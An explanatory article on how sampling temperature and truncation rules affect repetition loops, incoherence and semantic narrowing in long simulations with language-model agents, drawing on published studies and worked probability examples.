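# How sampling temperature and other decoding settings affect long simulations with language-model agents

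## Decoding settings and the forms of long-run breakdown

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses the term for whatever turns a trained model's output probabilities into a finished sequence, which excludes training and the wording of prompts. The best-known decoding setting is temperature (T), which sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1.

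A language-model agent is a program that gives a model a description of a situation and treats the model's reply as the words or actions of a person, firm or player. A simulation puts several such agents together. Each cycle in which they speak or act is a round, and one complete execution of the simulation is a run. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) studied single texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It showed that decoding for the most probable text tends to get stuck in repetition, while sampling from the full set of probabilities tends to produce nonsense. Simulations are more complicated because the agents read one another's output and base new text on it.

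Suppose two teams run the same agents in the same game, one at temperature 0 and the other at 0.8. After several hundred rounds, one team sees orderly agreement and the other sees confusion. How much of that difference comes from the temperature?

Something close to this has happened with GovSim, a game about sharing a common resource. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the game in *Cooperate or Collapse* and ran it at temperature 0. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran it at 0.8 in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Comparing their results cannot answer the question, because Shen and colleagues also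 used newer models and, in most conditions, added statements to the prompts about how the agents regard one another. Both teams also ran the game for at most twelve simulated months, which is short. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had groups of two or three agents play for up to 500 rounds, but always at 0.7.

When studies run at different temperatures get different results, differences in their prompts are a serious alternative explanation. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published naming game in which 24 agents repeatedly choose one of two letters and score when they match a partner. In their baseline, 35% of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When they changed the instructions so that the model answered as a player instead of as an outside observer, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times faster. If two teams had reported these results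 at different temperatures, a reader could easily have credited the temperature. A temperature sweep, which repeats an experiment at several temperatures with everything else held fixed, isolates the effect of temperature.

### From probabilities to a token

At each step, the model outputs a raw score zᵢ for every candidate token i. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the token's probability, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The scores depend on all the text so far, so the model computes new ones after every token.

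Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes this as a dart landing uniformly at random on a segment of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The token whose piece the dart hits is the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the longest piece, so in principle it picks the same token every time it is given the same text.

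Temperature rescales the pieces before the dart flies. The rule divides every score by T:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Since each score equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant common to all tokens, and the constant cancels in the division, the same rule in terms of the original probabilities is

pᵢ(T) ∝ pᵢ^(1/T)

At T = 1, the model's token probabilities are unchanged. As T grows very large, all tokens approach the same probability. As T approaches 0, the probability concentrates on the most likely token, which is the one greedy decoding picks. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so "temperature 0" is a conventional name for greedy decoding. Piatti and colleagues describe their own temperature-0 setting as greedy decoding.

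Suppose a fishing agent is about to write its catch and has only two possible continuations, "10" with probability 0.9 and "15" with probability 0.1 at T = 1. The odds are 9 to 1, and temperature raises them to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 they become 81 to 1, so "10" has probability 81/82, or about 0.988. At T = 2 they become 3 to 1, so "10" has probability 0.75.

Piatti and colleagues set the numbers so that five agents fishing a full lake can each take 10 tons every month without shrinking the stock. The last column below gives the chance that at least one of five such agents takes 15 tons in a given month, assuming they choose independently.

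| T | Odds of "10" over "15" | Probability of "10" | Chance that at least one of five agents writes "15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | no draw | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 6% |
| 0.8 | about 15.6 to 1 | 0.940 | 27% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.900 | 41% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 0.750 | 76% |

Every row uses the same model and prompt. Overfishing never happens in the first row but happens in most months in the last.

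Temperature changes the probabilities of candidate tokens without changing their order, and the size of the change depends on the starting probabilities. Two tokens at 0.5 each stay at 0.5 at any temperature above 0. If one token has a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.999, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the rarer token's chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 33. Higher temperatures therefore raise the probabilities of the rarest tokens by the largest factor. Experimenters often combine temperature with a truncation rule, such as top-k or top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw, and sometimes with a repetition or frequency penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

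The two-way choice is a simplification. Most agents write some reasoning before they choose a move, and temperature affects every token of that reasoning. The probability that an agent overfishes is then the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to overfishing. Raising that sum to the power 1/T does not give the right answer for another temperature, so the effect of temperature on a real agent's actions needs to be measured.

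### Once round the agent cycle

Each agent's turn begins with the software assembling a prompt. It contains the rules, often a description of the character the agent plays, the current state of the game, an instruction about the form of the answer, and the history: the earlier messages, actions and memories that the designer lets the agent see. Designs differ most in this last part. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, show every player the full record of everyone's past contributions. The agents in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), who play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network, see only what their neighbours did and earned in the previous round. *Generative Agents* (2023), which placed 25 or so characters' worth of ambition in a simulated village,

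ranks each character's stored observations by recency, importance and relevance and puts only the top-ranked ones into the prompt.

The software then calls the model. Decoding happens only at this step, once for each token of the reply. A parser then has to turn the reply into a message or a move. Huynh and colleagues, for instance, take the move from the reply's final line. If the parser finds nothing usable, the software may ask the model again or assign a fallback action, a move fixed in advance for unreadable output. The software then carries out the move, updates the game and adds the result to the history, so it becomes part of the next round's prompts.

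Shen and colleagues define an agent's output on each turn as a function of the task, the history available to it and the text of its instructions. The history at round t + 1 contains the outputs of round t, so any effect of decoding on those outputs also affects the next round's input.

Suppose that in the first month of the fishery simulation, one agent samples "15" and the other four sample "10". Together they catch 55 tons, and the remaining 45 double to 90. The second month therefore starts with fewer fish, and the history shows who took more. All five agents now receive different prompts than they would have if that agent had also sampled "10". They may complain, forgive or take more themselves, and each reply also becomes part of the history. Under greedy decoding, the same model would never produce this history, because it would always choose "10", with probability 0.9, over "15",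 with probability 0.1.

Carry-over also happens within a single reply. The model conditions each token on the ones before it, so one implausible token can derail everything after it, as Aboulalaâ points out. Between rounds, the amount of history the designer includes in the prompt determines how long an accident affects later moves. Liu and colleagues varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. By their account, in the runs where cooperation decayed, an occasional stray defection provoked retaliation, and a long history kept both in the prompt for many rounds, making further defection more likely. They held the temperature at 0.7 throughout, so their experiment offers evidence about carry-over but doesn't show how temperature affects the frequency of stray defections.

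### Three forms of breakdown

The literature uses "collapse" for most of the ways long runs go wrong, as well as for empty lakes and failed cooperation. Three forms of breakdown in the text itself therefore need separate names. The examples are invented, and all come from the fishery.

A **repetition loop** is output that keeps repeating the same words or sentences. For example, an agent says in month 60, "Thank you all. Let us keep monitoring the lake and meet again next month." The next agent repeats the same two sentences, and so does everyone in every later month, even when the lake is nearly empty. Loops also occur within a single reply. Holtzman and colleagues counted a text as stuck when it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens appearing three or more times in a row. Models newer than GPT-2 also loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning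 Models Loop?* that open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, often loop at low temperature or under greedy decoding.

**Incoherence** is output whose words no longer form connected, interpretable text. For example, an agent might write, "Ten the lake lantern, quota upward of Tuesday we fish agreeing salt." A strict parser rejects this, and the simulation uses the fallback action. A lenient parser finds the word "ten" and records a catch of 10 tons, so the table of catches looks orderly even though the conversation no longer makes sense.

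**Semantic narrowing** is harder to see. The wording keeps changing while the range of meanings shrinks or stops growing. In month 20, for example, an agent says that the group must protect the lake for its children. In month 90 another says that stewardship of these waters is a bequest to those who follow, and in month 180 a third calls every fish they spare a promise to tomorrow's fishers. No sentence repeats, and a count of distinct words would keep rising, even though the agents have said nothing new for 160 months.

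Detecting this requires measuring meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three agents talk without a set topic for 1,000 rounds, in 15 runs across five models. They converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They then measured the distances between blocks on a scale where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Vocabulary kept growing, but the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.192 from the first ten.

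That distance alone would not prove much, because any group that stays on topic stays near where it began. Kong and colleagues therefore also measured the spread of meanings within a block, which fell slightly between the early and late parts of the runs (by 0.020 on a normalised scale). They then compared the agents with Reddit discussions matched for topic and length, which ranged more widely. The Reddit comparison is more persuasive because the fall in spread is so small. Their term, semantic collapse, is broader than narrowing as defined here, since it also covers separate runs that stay close to one another in meaning.

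### Stable play that is not a loop

A record of moves can look like a repetition loop even when nothing has broken down. Two players who cooperate in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma produce the same entry hundreds of times, and this may be sensible play. Liu and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and game, and in 10 of them cooperation stayed at 95% or higher at every history length. The agents' written reasoning in those 10 contained more language about long-term consequences than in the combinations where cooperation decayed, which would be unlikely if the text were stuck on one phrase.

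Huynh and colleagues show why an agent's moves alone are not enough to tell whether it has weighed the risk. In their game, six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, the players lose their remaining savings with probability p. Contributing 2 every round meets the target exactly, so an agent that does this may have weighed the risk, or it may split the target equally whatever the risk is. Varying p helps distinguish these two explanations. Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five still contributed when p was zero and contributing could only cost them money.

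That looks more like a fixed habit than a response to the stakes, but it is not a repetition loop. A habit can appear in the first round, before there is any history to copy, whereas a loop copies text already in the prompt or the reply. Changing the partners' behaviour does not reliably distinguish the two, because an agent with a fixed habit may ignore the change just as a looping one would, so someone has to read the replies.

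## Why low temperature leads to repetition

Low temperature favours the most likely token, which produces a repetition loop only if that token keeps repeating earlier text. Experiments since 2019 have found that this happens often, largely because of how models learn. This limits what a higher temperature can fix.

### The most probable text

Many early text generators searched for the most probable continuation, which Holtzman and colleagues call maximization-based decoding. Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step. Beam search is more thorough because it extends several partial continuations at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. Both methods rest on the assumption that a good model gives good text a high probability.

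Holtzman and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the texts ended in a repeating phrase, compared with 0.28% of the human originals. The rate was 0.22% when they sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities (T = 1). Intermediate temperatures gave rates between those of greedy decoding and unmodified sampling. When they sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens, 0.78% of texts ended in repetition at T = 1 and 8.86% at T = 0.7.

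People do not write the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while greedily decoded text had 1.50. They conjecture that the gap comes from language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, text in which every word is as predictable as possible will not resemble human text, however good the model.

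Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed repetition mainly to training instead. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles, gave it 50-word openings and had it write 100 more words greedily. On average, 43% of the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. One continuation listed several languages and then repeated "Portuguese" until the end. Another repeated "We're going to crash." In a third, an athlete "was named" to one honour after another, each time on a new date, so a search for identical sentences would miss the repetition.

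The team then kept greedy decoding but changed the training, using a method called unlikelihood training that lowers the probability of tokens that would repeat earlier text. The share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text, and the model still predicted the next word of real articles as accurately as before. So greedy decoding does not have to produce this much repetition, and two simulations run at temperature 0 can have very different risks of looping if their models were trained differently. The result is weaker evidence about what caused the repetition in the first place, because a penalty on repetition could reduce it whatever the cause.

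### How a repeated sentence reinforces itself

A single repetition is harmless, but Holtzman and colleagues noticed that models often keep repeating a phrase because its probability rises each time it appears. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this directly in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They pasted a sentence into the model's input up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in the sentence at every repetition.

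In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model given only "I love" assigns some probability to "oranges". Given "I love oranges. I love", it usually assigns a higher probability, because the input now contains a case in which "oranges" followed those words. Across 3,000 sentences, more than 90% of token probabilities were higher the second time the sentence appeared. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. The effect appeared even in sentences made of randomly chosen words. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to copy what came next in an earlier passage when the preceding words match.

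The probability of a repeated sentence rose faster and levelled off higher when the sentence was more probable to begin with. This makes greedy decoding prone to loops, because it writes highly probable sentences, which repetition reinforces most strongly. It also always picks the most probable token, so it can't leave a loop once copying becomes the most likely continuation. Sampling helps because it writes less probable sentences and sometimes draws a token that breaks the pattern.

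This account explains why loops persist, but it explains less well where the copying shortcut came from. Consecutive identical sentences are very rare in human writing, at about 0.02% in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the source in the training data. According to Pipis and colleagues' summary of that work, models repeated themselves more when their training text contained more repetition, and looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved the example answers used to train them to follow instructions.

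Reasoning models partly reversed that progress. Their training text includes long passages of working in which the writer restates the problem, doubts a step, goes back and tries again. These habits are useful in moderation, but they repeat earlier material. Pipis and colleagues found that the ordinary instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4 looped very little, while reasoning models built from the same families looped heavily.

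### Looping in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Answers could run to 30,000 tokens. The researchers counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They switched off repetition penalties and kept each model's default truncation rules.

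All nine models looped at low temperature, and looping declined as the temperature rose. The rates under greedy decoding varied widely.

| Model | Parameters | Answers that looped at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
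| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 32 billion | 4% |

Although the criterion looks strict, loosening it produces false alarms. When the team flagged any 10-gram that appeared ten times, QwQ's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read answers that only the looser rule had caught, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a long algebraic expression that the solution needed repeatedly. The looser rule would also wrongly flag a transcript of agents who keep quoting the same quota or rule.

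Larger models looped less within each family, and models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating lines that announced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." An agent that looped like this would already have chosen its move, but the parser would determine whether the simulation recorded it.

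The comparison between OpenThinker3 and QwQ is the most informative about causes. OpenThinker3 was made by distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) on text written by a larger one (the teacher), in this case QwQ. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop as rarely as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 30% of the time and QwQ 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

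They examined one of these loops, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B was asked for the probability that a certain word contains the letter G and ended up endlessly restating that each word is a sorted pair of letters. They cut the answer off where the final loop began and had both the student and its teacher continue from there. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at each of two temperatures and had GPT-5 check them for a useful idea. At T = 0.7, GPT-5 found one in 1 of the student's continuations and in 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Raising the temperature helped the student, but it remained far behind the teacher. This is one problem, graded by another model, so it illustrates the explanation more than it proves it.

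### When the useful step is hard to learn

An error in learning can lead to a loop when a model must choose between a useful step that is hard to learn and a repetitive step that is easy to learn. In a proof, the useful step is harder to learn because it differs from problem to problem, whereas restating the question is much the same each time.

Pipis and colleagues turn this into a proposition. Imagine n kinds of situation that occur equally often in the training text. In situation i, the text takes the correct step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy step a₀ with probability p. The correct step is different in each situation, while the easy step is always the same. Now take a learner that cannot tell the situations apart. It must use one set of probabilities for all of them: q₀ for the easy step and qᵢ for each of the n correct steps. Training minimises the average loss

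ℓ = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one step to another cannot reduce the loss. This requires p/q₀ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) to equal the same number, μ, for every i. Then q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). All the probabilities together add up to 1/μ, so μ must be 1, which leaves

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step appears in the training text 70% of the time, but the learner gives the easy step a probability of 0.3 and each correct step only 0.14. These probabilities match the overall frequencies, since 30 of every 100 training examples take the easy step and 14 take each of the five correct ones. A learner that gave each correct step 0.18 and the easy step 0.1 would have a higher average loss (1.89 against 1.74, using natural logarithms), so training would move it back towards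 those frequencies. The easy step becomes the single most likely one whenever n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 here, so three indistinguishable situations are enough.

Greedy decoding then takes the easy step every time. If that step leads back to the same situation, the agent loops, even though progress was made more than half the time in the training text. Applying the temperature rule to these probabilities gives the following:

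| T | Easy step, flawed learner | Correct step, flawed learner | Correct step, perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A higher temperature harms the perfect learner and helps the flawed one only to a limited extent. Temperature preserves the order of the options, so the correct step can never become more likely than the easy step or the four wrong steps that the flawed learner confuses with it. Even at an extremely high temperature, the probability of the correct step would only approach one in six.

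The proposition describes an extreme case, since real models can usually tell situations apart to some degree. Pipis and colleagues built a maze to test whether a trained network behaves this way. A start node leads to a central node with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. In the training walks, each move goes one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 or back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the centre is hard, because every other node has a single way forward.

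They trained a small model of about 85 million parameters on these walks. Taehyun Kim later pointed out that the training had failed to mask the padding, the filler tokens that bring sequences to equal length, and the team retrained the affected models. After retraining, the model under greedy decoding mostly bounced between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When they shortened the branches, which makes the right one easier to learn, the same model solved nearly every maze and greedy looping disappeared. Looping returned when they shrank the model. With short branches and greedy decoding, a 12-layer model never returned from the centre to the start, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per maze and a 1-layer model about 53 times. Among the real models, smaller ones also looped more, and harder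 problems caused more loops.

### Small errors that persist

Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the training walk picks one of the five branches at random, follows it to the end and, if the goal is not there, returns to the centre and tries again. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the centre. The trained model came close, but its small errors were correlated over time, so a branch that it slightly favoured on one visit usually remained the favourite on the next.

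Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, even if its lead over the next is slight. With this setting, the model kept re-entering the same one or two branches of the maze. It visited its most-visited branch 11.84 times on average and reached the goal in 44.43% of mazes. At every tested temperature above 0, that average fell to about 2.1 visits and the model reached the goal in about 99% of mazes.

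A small preference for one branch would explain why so little randomness was enough. Suppose the favoured branch has a probability of 0.25 and the other four have 0.1875 each. At T = 0.2, the favoured branch's probability rises only to 0.51, so the model tries a different branch on about half its visits. In the earlier case, where the easy step had a probability of 0.3 and each of the others had 0.14, the same temperature left a 90% chance of taking the easy step.

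Part of the model's tendency to keep choosing the same branch must come from its training, rather than from copying its own earlier choice as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Pipis and colleagues tested this by tracking the second most likely branch. Greedy decoding never takes that branch, so the model has no record of choosing it to copy. The second most likely branch still stayed the same across 60.29% of consecutive visits, compared with 80.46% for the most likely one.

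OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a real problem, counting the eight-digit numbers of a certain kind that are divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, found that it led to a contradiction and started again. An agent in a negotiation could likewise make an unworkable proposal, be told why it fails and then make the same proposal again. Counting repeated phrases could miss this because the wording may change each time.

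These two kinds of error explain why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Raising it gets the model out of the loop but doesn't correct the probabilities that led there, so answers can still be longer than necessary. When the errors were small, the model's walks at T = 1 averaged 29.56 tokens, about the same as a perfect learner's 29.92. When the central choice was hard, in a version of the maze whose training walks also explored wrong branches, the model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The real models followed the second pattern. At high temperature, OpenThinker3 seldom looped but still wrote longer answers than QwQ.

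Changing the training data worked better in the maze. When the walks in the training data were slightly more likely to take unvisited branches, the model never re-entered a branch under greedy decoding and solved every maze. People running simulations with an already trained model can't change its training data, so they have to rely on temperature and repetition penalties.

### Loops in long inputs

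An agent late in a simulation has a long history to read and often only a short reply to write, whereas mathematics problems have short prompts and long answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the closest large test of the agent's situation. It covered 35 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), which answered questions about document collections of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The models were tested at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting.

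With 32,000-token inputs, most models almost never looped at any temperature. With longer inputs, some looped noticeably, and they nearly always looped most often at temperature 0.

| Model | Input length (tokens) | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
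| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Roig lists ten such cases, and in eight of them the rate falls at every step up in temperature. The size of the fall varies widely. GLM 4.7 almost stops looping at T = 1, while Qwen3 4B still loops in about one answer in twelve. Roig describes GLM 4.7's change as a 48-fold difference, which is accurate but depends on a very small rate at T = 1. In absolute terms, the higher temperature prevents looping in about 25 of every 1,000 answers.

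Loops also became more common within a single model as inputs got longer. At temperature 0, GLM 4.7's loop rate rose from zero at 32,000 tokens to 0.29% at 128,000 and 2.59% at 200,000. Comparing lengths across the whole study is less reliable, because only 26 of the models took the 128,000-token test and only 11 took the 200,000-token test. Roig suggests that longer inputs give a model more chances to fall into a repetitive pattern, but did not test that explanation.

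The study also counted any answer that reached the maximum output length as a loop, without checking for repetition directly, so a long answer that never repeated itself would count too. Rambling at temperature 1 would inflate the count at the high end, which could hide part of the temperature effect but could not create it. Long, orderly answers at temperature 0 would be a bigger problem, and only checking the outputs for repeated text would rule them out. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells business software, and reports that nobody has yet replicated the findings with a different test.

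Roig's task also differs from a simulation because each question stands alone and the long inputs are documents generated from templates, whereas an agent's history contains earlier model output, including any repetition already in it. The study therefore shows that long inputs can make temperature 0 riskier, but its rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would loop in round 300.

### How long a loop lasts

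Temperature determines how long a loop is likely to continue once it has started. In a simplified example, an agent keeps repeating the sentence "Let us keep monitoring the lake." Its one realistic chance to leave the loop on each pass is at the first word, where the model either starts the sentence again or writes one particular alternative. At T = 1, the probability of starting again is 0.9.

If the chance of leaving is e on every pass, the average number of passes until the agent leaves is 1/e. At T = 1, e is 0.1 and the average is 10. At other temperatures, the odds of continuing are 9 raised to the power 1/T, so e = 1/(1 + 9^(1/T)) and the average is

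1 + 9^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 this gives 82 passes, and at T = 0.2 about 59,000. Under greedy decoding the agent never leaves the loop. If the sentence is eight tokens long, 59,000 passes would take about 470,000 tokens. Pipis and colleagues allowed 30,000 tokens for an answer, so in practice the output limit would end the loop.

Low temperature prolongs repetition more when the probability of leaving the loop is split among more alternatives. If the remaining 0.1 is divided among ten alternatives of 0.01 each, the average at T = 1 is still 10 passes. At T = 0.5, the average is 811 passes, compared with 82 for a single alternative, because low temperature reduces small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones.

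These figures assume that the probability of continuing stays at 0.9, but self-reinforcement raises it. Pipis and colleagues traced two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops token by token and found that the probability of the most likely token climbed toward 1 as the repetition went on. They produced the same build-up in the first maze by making one training walk in 1,000 an endless loop. At T = 0.2, this raised the average number of returns to the start from 6.16 to 33.52. This result also supports the training-data explanation, since a tiny amount of repetitive data made loops much harder to leave.

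Suppose repetition raises the probability that the model will keep repeating itself from 0.9 to 0.99, and the probability stays there. The model will then take much longer to stop, especially at low temperature.

| T | Average passes if the probability stays at 0.9 | Average passes once it has reached 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never leaves | never leaves |
| 0.2 | about 59,000 | about 9.5 billion |
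| 0.5 | 82 | about 9,800 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 313 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

The same rise in probability multiplies the wait by 10 at T = 1, by about 120 at T = 0.5 and by about 160,000 at T = 0.2. The true average lies between the two columns, because the agent may leave before the probability has finished rising. A higher temperature helps most in this early period, before the loop becomes much harder to leave at any of these temperatures. If the probability stays at 0.9 for the first ten passes, the agent has a 65% chance of leaving within them at T = 1, about 12% at T = 0.5 and less than 0.02% at T = 0.2.

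A model that escapes one loop can fall into another, because the repeated text is still in its input. In the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B eventually got past its repeated mistake, then got stuck again listing the same few sums. QwQ recovered every time when Pipis and colleagues started it from the first contradiction, but when they gave it the text up to the second loop, all five of its greedy continuations fell into that same loop.

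## Why high temperature leads to incoherent text

A higher temperature shortens loops by making less likely tokens more probable, but most of those tokens are wrong. A model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and at many points in a text only a handful make sense. Each of the others has a tiny probability, but their combined probability can be large. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the "unreliable tail" and blame them for the nonsense GPT-2 wrote when sampling from its unmodified probabilities.

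A model gives every token some probability, because exponentiating a score always produces a positive number (Tang, Liu and colleagues, *Top-nσ*, 2024). Training also pushes the model to spread probability across many candidates, because it must give some to every continuation in its training text (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding*, 2024).

### How the tail grows

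Suppose one token fits the context and has a probability of 0.99, while 50,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally. The good token is then 4.95 million times as likely as any single one of the others. Temperature raises that ratio to the power 1/T, so the odds of drawing a tail token instead of the good one are

50,000 / 4,950,000^(1/T)

At T = 1, the odds of sampling a token from the tail are about 1 to 100. At T = 2, the good token is only about 2,225 times as likely as each of the 50,000 tail tokens, so the odds are 22 to 1 in favour of the tail. The last column below assumes that every step of a 100-token reply has the same odds.

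| T | Tail's share of each draw | Chance of at least one tail token in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 1.2 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Above about T = 1.42, the tail has more total probability than the good token. Real tails are uneven and a model's confidence changes from word to word, so this figure does not predict the temperature at which a particular model's text becomes incoherent. The calculation does show why the change can be sudden, and why sampling without truncation can produce incoherent text even at T = 1.

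### After the first bad token

A bad token also makes later ones worse. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2's freely sampled text had a higher perplexity than human text, meaning that the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens in its own text. They concluded that each unlikely token made it harder for the model to return to ordinary text.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a larger GPT-2 model continued a passage about Barack Obama's birthplace. The continuation began with his citizenship and went on, "He's the president, and I'm the president of the United States." It then closed a quotation mark and added a date in 2009, by which point the biography had become a quoted speech by someone else.

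Suppose a stray word lowers the probability of the best next token at T = 1 from 0.99 to 0.9, and the same 50,000 tokens share the rest. At T = 0.7, the chance of sampling one of those tokens rises from 0.001% to 0.04%, so the text will probably recover. At T = 1.2, the chance rises from 12% to 49%, so one error makes another far more likely.

### Cutting off the tail

Truncation rules remove the least likely tokens before sampling and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a fishing agent has written "I will catch" and has eight possible next tokens, three of them numbers and five of them unrelated words, such as "lantern".

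| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10" | 6 | 69.9% | 48.1% |
| "9" | 5 | 25.7% | 29.2% |
| "12" | 3 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Each unrelated word | 0 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 3, it keeps the three numbers at both temperatures, because temperature does not change the order of the tokens by probability. Choosing k is difficult because, as Holtzman and colleagues note, a small k excludes good words when many would fit, and a large k lets in bad ones when few would fit.

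"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which adds tokens to the candidate pool in order of probability, highest first, until their combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "10" and "9" are enough. At T = 2, the three numbers have a combined probability of only 88%, so the pool also includes one of the unrelated words.

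*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 7.0% at T = 1, which leaves only "10" and "9". At T = 2 the cutoff falls to 4.8%, so "12" is kept too. This setting keeps any token whose score is within 2.3 × T of the highest, so the unrelated words, which score 6 points below the highest, would be kept from about T = 2.6.

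Top-nσ, the rule that Tang and colleagues proposed, works on the scores directly. It computes their standard deviation, σ, and keeps every token within n standard deviations of the highest score, M. In the example σ is 2.38, so with n = 1 the cutoff is 3.62 and the rule keeps "10" and "9". Temperature divides every score by T, which also divides M and σ by T. The condition for keeping a token is therefore

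zᵢ/T ≥ M/T − nσ/T

and multiplying through by T gives zᵢ ≥ M − nσ, the same condition as at T = 1. The rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

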